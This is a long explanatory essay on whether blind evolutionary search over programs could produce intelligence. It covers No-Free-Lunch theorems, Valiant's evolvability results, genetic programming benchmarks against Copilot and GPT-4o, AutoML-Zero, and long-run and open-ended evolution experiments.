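According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods perform equally over a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always yields a function in the set. In the example, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions, or about 6 percent, meet this condition, and in large spaces the share becomes negligible. Shuffling destroys structure, such as the hills on a map when its heights are shuffled, so Igel and Toussaint think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form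 such a set.

### Does the advantage have to come from a designer?

Marks and the mathematician William Dembski, another supporter of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue about where a search's success comes from. They compare the chance p that random search will succeed with the chance q that another search will succeed in the same number of tests. The other search's "active information" is log₂(q/p) bits. Marks's letter frequencies add about 18 bits, because they made his sentence 200,000 times as likely. The sample run of Weasel has roughly 120 bits.

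Dembski and Marks argue that since no method has an advantage on average, an advantage on a particular problem must reflect information about that problem, which the designer of the search must have supplied. Jonathan Bartlett, a programmer and philosopher, used the theorem similarly in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020). Responding to a project that evolved machine-learning algorithms, he objected that no search is good for every space.

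If this argument ruled out evolutionary search, it would also rule out human engineering, because the theorem applies to any method of choosing what to try next. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, likewise concludes that a scientist who forms more accurate theories than a colleague in one set of possible universes will form less accurate ones in the rest. This does not make science or evolutionary search impossible, because each needs to work only in the universe where it takes place.

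The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions, most of which nobody would ever meet. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 fitness functions that give each 20-bit string a score of 0 or 1, and a typical one has no description much shorter than a list of its million or so scores. Programs of up to 1,000 bytes can compute fewer than 2^8,001 of these functions. Almost any fitness function that a person could write down therefore belongs to a tiny and unusually orderly minority.

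Wolpert accepts only part of this reply. He and Macready never claimed that the world is uniform, and he describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods. But he points out that a non-uniform world doesn't automatically favour a particular method. If only the two functions crossed out above ever arose, the contrary method would succeed on both and the persistent method on only one. Wolpert makes the same point about attempts to refute the theorem with algorithmic information theory, which in his view simply assume that short programs are more likely. A method does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on, and somebody has to show that the alignment exists.

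Active information measures this alignment but not its source. On the six functions that remained in the example, two random tests succeed 72 percent of the time and the persistent method succeeds 83 percent of the time, so the persistent method has about 0.2 bits of active information. The figure would be the same whether a designer, physics or luck had made neighbours alike. Dembski and Marks are right that an evolutionary search cannot succeed without a suitable landscape, but whoever supplies one need not know the answer, just as Marks's egg taster did not need to know the recipe.

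The theorem also has exceptions. *Coevolutionary free lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) describes one in coevolution, where candidates compete with one another instead of facing a fixed fitness function. Suppose the aim is to find the player whose worst result against any opponent is least bad. Once a player has suffered the worst possible defeat, further tests of it are wasted, and a method that moves on to another player will choose better champions on average. Some methods are therefore better than others across all games, but that is no reason to think any of them leads to high intelligence. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem also fails for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. That exception is of little use here because programs are discrete.

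### Is program code too brittle to evolve?

At a 1966 Wistar Institute symposium on mathematical challenges to evolutionary theory, the French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger doubted that programs have a suitable landscape. A single misplaced character can stop a whole program from working, so he wanted to know why DNA tolerates random changes so much better. Eric Holloway, a computer engineer who has worked with Marks, retells this objection in Mind Matters' *Evolution And Artificial Intelligence Face The Same Basic Problem*.

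Holloway compares the difficulty to a word ladder, a game in which players change one letter at a time and must make a valid word at every step. CAT becomes DOG through COT and COG, but no ladder leads from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. The game is stricter than evolution because it fixes the length of the word, forbids copying and deletion, and sets a single target in advance. But the comparison is still useful, because it also matters for programs how many of the variants one change away from a working program also work.

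Lanier argued in his magazine column *Jaron's World* that flipping one bit may crash a program, whereas a small change in DNA usually changes the creature only slightly, which makes gradual evolution possible. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, attributes the difficulty of evolving software to the space of working programs being very large and discrete. This can't be the whole explanation, because DNA is discrete too. In *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"* (2000), a mailing-list message about an earlier essay of Lanier's, the researcher Anders Sandberg argued that anyone who wants to evolve code must first find a way of writing it that isn't brittle. He still doubted that people could trust an operating system or a traffic controller made this way.

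### Measuring how brittle software is

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how random changes affected 22 existing programs, ranging from sorting routines of about 30 lines to widely used tools such as the text-search program grep. The programs came with 23,151 tests in all. The researchers made one random change to each copy of a program by duplicating a statement somewhere else, deleting one, or swapping two. They then repeated the experiment on assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. They changed only code that the tests ran, since changes elsewhere would have passed automatically.

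On average, 36.8 percent of the altered programs still passed every test. The lowest figure for any original program was 21.2 percent. Changes that leave a program passing every test are neutral mutations, at least as measured by those tests.

Poor tests would also produce high figures, so Schulte and colleagues compared programs with tests of different quality:

| Programs | Tests for each program | Average share of code tested | Average share of mutations that were neutral |
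|---|---|---|---|
| Four sorting routines | 10, designed to cover all the code | 100% | 26.7% |
| Four standard research programs | 1,608 to 13,494 | 91% | 29.8% |
| Fourteen real-world programs | 5 to 360 | 38% | 43.7% |

Better tests seem to catch more changes, but about a quarter of the mutations survived even the best ones. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort, a simple sorting routine, by hand. All 35 sorted correctly, and at least 29 did something differently from the original, such as printing different spaces or repeating a calculation. They cite an estimate from biology that roughly 30 percent of comparable mutations are effectively neutral in humans and their close relatives, and 16 percent in fruit flies. Software therefore doesn't look uniquely fragile, although passing a set of tests isn't the same as leaving an animal's reproduction unaffected.

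Another of their figures bears directly on Lanier's crashes. When they required only that altered versions of bubble sort compile and run without crashing, 84.8 percent passed. But these changes moved whole statements or instructions rather than inserting stray characters, most of which a compiler would reject, so Schützenberger's remark about a misplaced character may still be right. The result supports Sandberg, because a program's brittleness depends partly on the units in which it changes.

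Neutral mutations can also accumulate. Starting from a working sorting routine of fewer than 200 assembly instructions, Schulte and colleagues made one neutral change after another until they had 100 variants that were each 250 changes away from the original and still passed the tests. In another experiment, they planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the 11, at least one variant passed that test. Neutral mutations can therefore sometimes produce a useful change, although in this experiment a person had already written a correct program close to the buggy one.

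### Changes that never reach the output

A high share of neutral mutations does not show that selection can reach better programs. On a flat fitness landscape, almost every mutation is neutral, yet the search takes exponentially long. Neutral drift helps only if it brings the search next to programs that do something new and useful.

In genetic programming, many mutations are neutral because their effects disappear inside the program, as computer scientist William Langdon explains in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017). An evolved program is often a tree. Inputs and numbers enter at the leaves, each branching point combines the values below it, and the root gives the answer. A deterministic operation can lose information about its inputs but can never add any. If a program divides a number by 10 and drops the remainder, 62 and 67 both become 6, and no operation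 further up the tree can recover the original number from that result.

The deeper a change is in a program tree, the less likely it is to affect the output. If each operation lets a change through nine times out of ten, a change 50 levels below the root will affect the answer only about once in 200 times (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Langdon finds that in large trees, whole branches can give the same output whatever their leaves contain. He calls these branches constants, and they protect the offspring of a successful program from harmful changes.

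Deep program trees can hide helpful mutations as well as harmful ones. If a mutation deep in the tree creates half of a useful calculation, but its effect disappears before it reaches the root, the program's score stays the same and selection doesn't favour it. This robustness flattens the fitness landscape for the deeper parts of a program. It also wastes computing time, because evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing. According to *Going back to our roots*, a review of computing inspired by biology, evolved programs can grow almost without limit, but their behaviour doesn't always become more complex.

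### What can evolve with feasible resources

Measurements on existing programs cannot settle what selection could achieve in principle. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of this in *Evolvability* (2009). Biologists usually use "evolvability" to mean the capacity to produce useful variants when changed at random. Valiant defined it more narrowly, which let him prove that some things can evolve and others cannot.

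In his model, an organism faces conditions made up of n variables, each either on or off. An ideal function f gives the best response to every combination, also on or off. The organism's own rule, r, gains a point whenever it agrees with f and loses a point whenever it disagrees, so its average score, or performance, lies between −1 and 1. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. Generate a limited number of variants of r.
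2. Estimate the performance of each from a limited number of random experiences.
3. If some variants are better than r by at least a set margin, choose one of them at random.
4. If none is, choose at random among those that are about as good, including r itself.

A class of functions is evolvable if, for every f in the class and from any starting rule, this process will almost certainly bring the performance within a small distance ε of perfect. To keep the process feasible, the numbers of variants, experiences and generations may grow no faster than a fixed power of n and 1/ε.

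Valiant proved that one evolvable class is the monotone conjunctions, which are rules of the form "respond when x₁ and x₄ are both on", provided that all combinations of the variables are equally common. Mutations add a variable, remove one or swap one for another. Suppose the ideal rule is to respond when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all on, and evolution starts from a rule that always responds. Valiant notes that the first improvement may even be a mistake, as in this sequence:

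| Current rule: respond when these are all on | Share of conditions it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| (no condition, so always respond) | 7/8 |
| x₄ | 1/2 |
| x₁, x₄ | 1/4 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄ | 1/8 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1/16 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 |

Adding x₄ helps at first because it makes the rule respond less often. Once the right variables are in place, removing x₄ helps too. Each step improves the score, so selection can reach the right variables without advance information about which ones matter.

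A parity function, by contrast, responds when an odd number of the variables in some hidden set are on. A lamp with several switches, any of which turns it on or off, works this way. Suppose someone trying to predict whether the lamp is on knows about only nine of its ten switches. If all combinations are equally common, the unknown switch reverses the answer half the time, and the predictions are no better than a coin toss. A rule that leaves out one variable therefore scores exactly as badly as one that has every variable wrong. Only the correct set scores above chance, and with n variables there are 2^n possible sets.

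Valiant shows that no representation can give the plain a slope, relying on an earlier result about statistical queries. A learner in that setting never sees individual examples. It can only query averages over all of them, and the answers contain a small error. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) explains why this makes parity functions hard to learn. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a single query can be noticeably correlated with only a small fraction of them, and the usual answer, "no correlation", rules out only that fraction. With 100 variables and answers accurate to one part in a thousand, each query eliminates at most about two million of the 10^30 possibilities, so the learner may need more than 10^23 queries.

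Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives a simple equation about which variables belong to the hidden set, and with 100 variables, a computer can usually solve for the set from a little over 100 random examples. Selection by total score discards the information in these individual equations.

In the student preprint *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), Fidalgo and Ye ran Valiant's process on small problems. Parity never evolved with ten or more variables. Monotone conjunctions evolved in one or two generations, even with 50 variables, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a conjunction of ten variables is true for only about one random input in a thousand, so two unrelated conjunctions of that size agree on nearly every input. The results for majority functions, which respond when at least half the inputs are on, are more interesting.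 With neutral mutations allowed, 60 percent of runs succeeded with 50 variables, while without them no run succeeded with 20 or more. This is weak evidence, since they made only five runs in each setting without neutral mutations, but it suggests that drifting across a plateau can help when there is a slope on the other side.

### What this means for evolving programs

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's model of evolution is equivalent to a kind of learning. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if it can be learned from correlational statistical queries. These queries ask only how well a proposed function matches the target on average, which is also all that a fitness score measures. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to environments in which the target changes slowly.

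The equivalence means that whatever such a learner can do, some evolutionary process can do too. But the proof constructs that process from an existing learning algorithm, so it gives no reason to expect that arbitrary mutations of ordinary code would have the same power.

The negative half applies more directly to programs. Reyzin shows that a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time, can compute parity on n variables with only 2n + 1 states. No evolutionary process of Valiant's kind can therefore reliably evolve every small automaton. Ordinary programs can do everything that automata can, so a search over all short programs must also fail on some of them, however its designer arranges the mutations. A programmer who knew the hidden set could write the parity program in a few lines, so a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to evolve.

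These results concern whole classes of functions, and the programs people want may not resemble parity. The fitness function can also be more informative than a count of right and wrong answers. For example, a simple artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold. A score based on right and wrong answers is not enough to evolve such rules under every distribution of inputs. If the score also reflects how far off each answer is, a simple mutation scheme can evolve them, as long as the examples don't lie too close to the threshold.

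Valiant proposes that evolution overcomes this difficulty by proceeding in stages, each with a target that earlier stages have brought within reach. Suppose an environment first rewarded an organism for tracking one of the lamp's switches, then for the parity of two, then of three, and so on. Each stage would require finding only one more switch. Even if all 100 switches mattered, about 5,000 tests would be enough, instead of some 10^30. Valiant suggests that in nature the environment and the results of earlier evolution happened to combine to supply such stages. A programmer trying to supply them for parity in software would already have to know which switches control the lamp.

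## What has blind search over programs achieved so far?

The first well-known attempt to evolve computer programs did worse than random search. *A Learning Machine* (1958), by Richard Friedberg of IBM, described a simulated computer that ran programs of 64 instructions, each 14 bits long. The tasks were tiny, such as copying one bit between two places in memory. Friedberg's procedure kept two possible instructions for each position in the program and used one at a time. Whenever the program gave the right answer, the procedure credited every instruction in use. It swapped instructions with poor records for their alternatives, and occasionally replaced an old instruction with a new random one.

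In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, reported that the machine took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Friedberg, Bradford Dunham and James North had published improved versions in 1959, and the system did only a little worse than chance when given some useful instructions in advance. They argued that the idea was sound because machines with the credit system generally beat machines without it. Minsky disagreed because he thought the improvements had mainly made the search take larger random steps, which would bring any search closer to chance.

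A search can do worse than chance if it keeps trying near copies of a failed program. Most changes to a single instruction made no difference to the machine's answers, so the fitness landscape was mostly flat and gave the search little guidance. Random search tries an entirely new program each time, and the tasks were easy enough to solve by chance.

### Koza's genetic programming

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, had far more success from the late 1980s onwards. His genetic programming moves whole expressions around instead of changing single machine instructions, and it gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right. In one of his standard exercises, the computer looks for a formula that matches x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² when x is between −1 and 1. It has only the correct answers for about 50 values of x. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore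 and Advanced Vector Extensions*, run the exercise as follows (Koza's own version differs in details such as how it picks parents):

1. Choose the ingredients. Here they are x, some constants between −1 and 1, and the four operations of arithmetic.
2. Build a population of small random formulas, each stored as a tree.
3. Score each formula by the average distance between its answers and the correct ones.
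4. Draw seven formulas at random and make the best of them a parent. Do the same again for a second parent.
5. Copy the first parent, cut out a randomly chosen branch, and put a copy of a random branch from the second parent in its place. This is crossover.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are enough offspring to replace the population, then go back to step 3.

Suppose the parents are x × (x + x) and (x × x) − 1. Their average errors over the whole range are about 0.59 and 0.74. If crossover replaces the branch (x + x) with a copy of the second parent, the child is x × ((x × x) − 1), or x³ − x, and its error is 0.25. The child is also very close to the answer algebraically, because its square is the target formula.

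But a formula that always outputs 0 has an error of only 0.08, because the correct outputs are all small. Selection therefore favors a useless constant over a formula that is one multiplication away from correct. A large population helps because it may keep some formulas like x³ − x long enough for random variation to add that multiplication.

Koza did compare his method with random search. In his book *Genetic Programming* (1992), he generated millions of random programs without finding one that computed the parity of three inputs, which his evolutionary runs could find. (Valiant's result about parity rules out efficient evolution as the number of inputs grows. It doesn't rule out three.)

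### Inventions that competed with people's

Koza then turned to engineering. He called a result "human-competitive" if it met a standard such as matching a patented invention or improving on a published solution. In a 2010 survey, he counted at least 76 such results from many research groups, in fields including electrical circuits, antennas, lenses and quantum computing.

One of the best-known examples is a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. Koza's group started from a circuit with a signal source, a load and a wire that the evolving programs could replace. The programs added components such as capacitors and coils, and a standard simulator tested each circuit at 101 frequencies. One run produced a design that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917.

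People supplied the list of parts, the ways of joining them, the starting circuit, an accurate simulator and an exact description of what a good filter does, and evolution then found the arrangement of the parts and their values. Koza argued that a method deserves credit for how much it delivers relative to the human intelligence put into it. The filter does well by that standard, since nobody gave the computer a design for a filter. Still, a person had already turned "make a useful circuit" into a problem with a reliable numerical score, which would be much harder to do for intelligence.

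Koza also claimed that more computation had led to harder results. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, he says the number and complexity of the human-competitive results grew roughly in step with computing power over two decades. His group's typical runs averaged 3.4 days, but the run that produced two patentable inventions took 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes. He expected steadily more complex results as computers improved.

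The trend is evidence that evolution can use extra computing power, but it can't show how much of the progress was due to hardware, because over the same years the number of researchers grew, and they improved their methods and learned which problems suited those methods. People also chose the problems because they looked promising, so the list shows what evolution can do under good conditions, not how often it succeeds.

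### Yampolskiy's review

By 2018 researchers had published more than 10,000 works on genetic programming, and Yampolskiy asked why programmers still wrote software by hand. He looked for evolved programs that an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write. They had to be evolved from scratch and without human help, though they could call existing software libraries. He found none. In his view, every "human-competitive" result came from optimising a design rather than writing new software.

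Yampolskiy's most vivid examples come from AI Programmer, a system created by Becker and Gottschlich. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and that program's code ended in random characters with errors such as unmatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy also quotes an earlier review that found evolved programs contained at most two nested loops, and complaints from researchers in the field that too many papers dealt with toy problems.

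Yampolskiy's central finding was hard to dispute in 2018. Koza's filters were impressive, but they were not software, and nobody had evolved anything like a word processor. Yampolskiy's explanations are weaker. He says most improvements came from using more computing power to search more of the space, much as one would expect from random search, but he doesn't test this. Random search gains so little from extra computing power that the growth Koza described would be surprising if evolution were no better than chance.

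The AI Programmer figures also show that the system was accumulating partial successes, though very inefficiently. The longer message has 15 more characters than "hi" and took about 1,060 times as many generations. If each extra character had multiplied the work by 27, as it does for Dawkins's monkey, the factor would have been about 3 × 10²¹. Yampolskiy concedes that it may be unfair to single out this work, an unreviewed preprint, but he considers it representative.

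He also dismisses the possibility that the environments were too simple or the fitness functions too poor, because he considers the internet and virtual worlds complex enough. But a complex environment doesn't by itself reward useful programs, as he recognizes later in the review when he notes that an evolving operating system might need human users to judge it. And he counts it against evolutionary algorithms that educated people can't name the longest-running one, which has little bearing on what the algorithms can do.

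A different problem with the one-hour rule is that the time a programmer needs depends on what they already know. Someone who knows a famous algorithm can write it down in minutes, although inventing it may have taken researchers years.

### Programming exercises for evolution

A fairer test gives every system the same tasks and reports failures as well as successes. In 2015, Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published a set of 29 programming exercises for this purpose, drawn from introductory textbooks and programming competitions. Programs evolve using example inputs and their correct outputs, and must then also produce correct outputs for new inputs. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) rates the exercises at about beginner level. In *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021), Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf defend them as realistic because good programmers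 keep individual functions short. Few of the exercises would meet Yampolskiy's one-hour standard.

Some version of genetic programming has solved all but three of the 29 tasks. The criterion is lenient, since researchers usually make 100 runs and count a task as solved if one run succeeds. The standard limit is 300,000 programs tested per run.

Success also depends heavily on how a system represents its programs. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) compares the system MAKESPEARE with the best published results of two established systems, PushGP and G3P. On the Mirror Image exercise, PushGP succeeded in all 100 runs, while MAKESPEARE and G3P succeeded in one each. On Count Odds, MAKESPEARE succeeded in 80 runs, PushGP in 12 and G3P in 10. Evidently, a task on which selection can make steady progress in one system can give it little guidance in another.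 MAKESPEARE was also the first to solve Collatz Numbers, one of the three exercises that genetic programming had failed to solve.

Helmuth and Peter Kelly released 25 harder tasks in 2021, and changes in how selection works have made a clear difference on them. A program's total error doesn't show which tests it does well on, so Helmuth and his colleagues had already developed lexicase selection, which uses the tests one at a time. To choose a parent, the computer puts the tests in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first. Among those it keeps the ones that do best on the next, and so on until one program is left. A program that does unusually well on one difficult test can then have offspring even if its total score is poor. Valiant's limits apply to selection on average scores, so lexicase selection uses information that his model leaves out, though this doesn't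 prove that it can escape those limits.

With lexicase selection, PushGP solved 13 of the 25 tasks. It solved 17 when each generation used only a random quarter of the tests, which left enough computing time to try four times as many programs.

Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, ran this version of PushGP again. They gave it 200 examples for each task and a population of 1,000 programs, which changed only through random additions and deletions. Each run could last 1,200 generations, or 1.2 million programs. PushGP again solved 17 tasks, but it succeeded in more than half its runs on only five of them. Its success rate was below 20 percent on the other 12, and on four of those it succeeded just once in 100 runs. With 50 examples instead of 200, it solved 14 tasks. People therefore also have to supply many correct answers, which they must produce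 without already having the program.

None of these figures shows how random search would have done, since the comparisons were with other serious systems. Random search seems very unlikely to match PushGP on the harder tasks, but the size of the gap is unknown.

### Evolution against Copilot and GPT-4o

In *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021), Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf compared genetic programming with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant built on a language model. Copilot read an English description of each task and had up to ten attempts. It solved 24 of the 29 exercises in the older set, while the two best families of genetic programming had solved 25 each. In the newer set of 25, Copilot solved 15 and genetic programming solved 17.

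The near tie with Copilot makes evolution look better than it was. For the older exercises, Sobania and colleagues pooled the results of 54 papers and counted a task as solved if any run in any paper had succeeded. On the six newer tasks that only evolution solved, it succeeded in fewer than one run in ten. Evolution could also take days to find a program and often produced bloated code, while Copilot answered in seconds, usually with readable code.

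Copilot had a different kind of advantage, because it had learned from a huge collection of human code that may have included some of the answers. When the researchers typed only "Given a number of cents", it described a coin problem much like the one in the tests and wrote a function for it. But it also adapted its program correctly when they changed several of the numbers and steps in another exercise, so it wasn't only repeating answers from its training data.

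Hernandez and colleagues made the contest more even in 2025 by giving GPT-4o, a later language model, the same examples as PushGP. They also tried it with the examples and a written description together. These are the successes in 100 attempts on some of the tasks:

| Task | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples only | GPT-4o, examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 99 |
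| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 76 |
| Snow Day | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Spin Words | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of 25 | 17 | 15 | 18 |

PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o never solved under any conditions. That is a respectable result for blind variation, although PushGP tested up to 1.2 million programs in each run and GPT-4o wrote one program per attempt. These counts leave out the enormous computation used to train GPT-4o. Language models have since become far better at programming, so the GPT-4o results are out of date as a measure of what they can do. The PushGP results should remain useful for longer, as a record of what blind variation could do with beginners' exercises in 2025. A language model can also propose the changes in an evolutionary search, but the variation is then informed rather than blind.

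### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), from Google, provides the clearest measurement of evolution against random search. It evolved programs that could learn from data. Each program had three parts: *Setup* prepared the memory, *Predict* gave an answer for an example, and *Learn* adjusted the memory after the program received the correct answer. Mutations inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of an instruction's inputs, outputs or constants, or replaced a whole part with random instructions. At each step the computer mutated a copy of the best program in a small random sample and discarded the oldest program in the population.

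The study measured the difficulty of a task by generating random programs and counting how many did better than a standard method written by hand. For fitting a straight-line relationship, about one random program in 10 million was good enough. Evolution found good programs five times as often for the same number of trials. Its advantage grew as the tasks became harder, and when the data followed a curved relationship, random search found no good programs while evolution still did.

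This is the opposite of Friedberg's result, and we would expect it if partly correct learning programs earn partial credit. On a flat landscape, where they earn none, evolution would have had no advantage on any of the tasks. The count slightly understated evolution's advantage, because Real and colleagues credited each evolutionary run with at most one success.

But the experiments made the search much easier for both methods by allowing only the operations that a known solution needed and fixing the length of each part to match it. Without this help, random search would have failed on even the easiest tasks. Because the figure of five comes from this artificial setting, it matters less than the finding that the advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

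The curved data came from small neural networks with random settings. When the researchers scored programs on data from a single network, the evolved program copied the network's form and contained its settings as fixed numbers. It scored well without learning anything. When they used many networks with different settings, fixed numbers no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the settings by backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. The shift from memorising to learning came from a better fitness function, which people had to devise.

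In a second experiment, the researchers removed most of the restrictions and started with empty programs. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations, mostly high-school mathematics, that included no ready-made machine-learning methods. The programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. The researchers used 10,000 parallel processes, and runs typically lasted five days. At the speeds they report, such a run would test on the order of 10 trillion programs.

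In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a simple neural network on pairs of objects not used during evolution. The best program classified 84.1 percent of a final set of pictures correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for the simple network and 77.7 percent for a still simpler method. Evolution had produced several techniques that researchers already used, such as adding noise to the pictures and combining the settings from different stages of training.

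Evolution also adapted programs to their circumstances. The researchers started from a working network and allowed only a short period of training. All 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, a well-known way to learn quickly. With longer training, only three of 30 did, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

Even in the unrestricted experiment, people chose the division into three parts, the operations, the labelled pictures and the small practice tasks that reduced the computation needed for testing. Afterwards they tidied the best program and tuned its constants. The available instructions could not express convolution, a technique that good image recognition already depended on, and a network with more layers would have had to discover each layer separately. The evolved programs were old-fashioned by the standards of machine learning in 2020, and they are more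 so now. Still, *AutoML-Zero* is stronger evidence about blind variation than anything in Yampolskiy's review, which was published two years earlier.

### What happens after a million generations

Yampolskiy predicted that nobody would run an evolutionary algorithm for very long, because its output would soon stop improving. Langdon has spent years on roughly this kind of long run. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, he evolved logic programs for up to 100,000 generations. The task had 64 possible inputs, and in a typical run the whole population answered all 64 correctly by generation 312. The programs went on growing, some to more than 100 million nodes, but the part that affected the answer stayed at a few hundred nodes.

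Langdon and Banzhaf therefore switched to Koza's x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² exercise, in which an imperfect formula can keep becoming slightly more accurate. They used three sizes of population:

| Formulas in the population | Runs | Generations in each run | Times a run beat its own record | Runs nearly right on at least 47 of the 48 test points | Largest formula (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | fewer than 10,000 | 389 to 3,583 | 10 | 15 million |
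| 500 | 6 | 24,000 to 112,000 | 664 to 5,852 | 4 | 400 million |
| 48 | 11 | 143,000 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 2,921 | 0 | 397 million |

Accuracy kept improving in most of the runs with larger populations, sometimes until the end, but by smaller and smaller amounts. One run with a population of 4,000 formulas reduced the average error to about one part in a billion. All of these improvements were closer approximations of a single formula, the square of x³ − x. A tree of 15 nodes can express that formula exactly, but the evolved trees grew to millions of nodes.

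More generations did not make up for a smaller population. One run with 4,000 formulas lasted 6,370 generations and tested about 25 million formulas. A run with 48 formulas that lasted a million generations tested 48 million and did worse. In one such run, the best formula from generation 19 to the end gave 0.077 for every value of x. Earlier formulas had come closer on more of the test points, but they died out because their average error was larger, which is the same reason a constant beats x³ − x.

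The longer runs slowed as the trees grew deeper, because fewer changes reached the output and more of the offspring scored the same as their parents. In one run with 500 formulas, the entire population had the same score in 30 percent of generations, so selection could not favor any formula over another. The trees also used up the computer's memory, which ended seven of the 11 runs with 48 formulas. The other four stopped at the million-generation limit.

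Faster hardware has since made such runs routine, and Langdon reports that a million generations now take weeks on one computer. But in *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021), he concludes that progress in deep programs slows so much that a single deep structure is unlikely to evolve into a complex system. He suggests evolving many shallow programs that pass information to one another, and illustrates the idea with 1,300 small trees that average about nine levels deep. This would let more mutations affect the output, but the design alone doesn't show that such a system would keep improving.

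His most recent experiments evolve lists of instructions instead of trees, and use no language model. The task in *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming* (2025) is to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The programs grew to as many as 4 million instructions over 100,000 generations, and typically still improved hundreds of times in the later stages of a run. A longer account, *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026), finds that almost all the instructions in these programs move information around without losing any. The long programs were nevertheless hard to disrupt by mutation or crossover, so lists of instructions do not avoid the robustness that slowed the trees. The late improvements were also all in predicting the same series of numbers.

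## Does artificial evolution keep producing new abilities, or does it stall?

Langdon's programs kept improving for tens of thousands of generations, but only at the task they started with. Life on Earth, by contrast, began with single cells and later produced eyes, wings and brains. Researchers call this open-ended evolution. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) informally defines it as evolution in which "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". Machine intelligence would need something like it to keep growing.

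### How to tell whether evolution has stalled

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard worked out a way to measure this. Their method keeps a count for each type of organism, called its activity, and at each step adds the number of living members of that type. A type that stays common for a long time therefore builds up high activity.

Useless types can also last a while by luck. To allow for this, the researchers run a "shadow" of the same world, where births and deaths happen at the same times but chance alone decides which individuals reproduce and which die. If hardly any type in the shadow gets past a count of 1,000, then a type in the real run that reaches 10,000 (200 members for 50 steps) probably succeeded because of selection.

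The test then tracks how many types exist at once, how often new types pass the threshold, and how much activity the average type has built up. Evolution counts as unbounded if new types keep passing the threshold and at least one of the other two figures grows without limit, and as bounded if both of those figures level off.

By this test, the fossil record shows unbounded evolution. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau found none in the artificial worlds he tested. A later world, Geb, did pass. Its creatures fight and reproduce under the control of evolving neural networks, but it has produced nothing like the variety of life on Earth.

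That result suggests the test is too easy. The test also requires somebody to decide what counts as a type, and no finite run can show that a trend will continue forever. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best available, but points out that it does not distinguish novelties that build on earlier ones from novelties that don't. For machine intelligence, this distinction matters most.

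A mathematical definition avoids some of these problems, but whether a system qualifies then depends on how complexity is measured. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* defines a system as open-ended if, at any moment, it will later reach a state of greater complexity. If complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the state, a computer that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on qualifies, because there are always larger numbers that take longer programs to produce. The paper's stricter version also requires that complexity not fall back much, which rules out plain counting. In December 2025, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* reported that researchers still had no full consensus on a definition. In practice, it is safer to look at what each system produced.

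### Tierra: parasites, then nothing much

The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early digital world, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself into free memory. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time while random errors changed their code. Programs became common by copying themselves well, and Tierra had no other fitness function.

Much of what followed surprised people. Some programs became parasites, losing their own copying code and using their neighbours' instead, which let them shrink to 45 instructions. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by "hyper-parasites" that took processor time from the parasites, and by programs that could reproduce only in groups. But the process eventually "peters out", as *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (Gregor and Besse, 2021) puts it.

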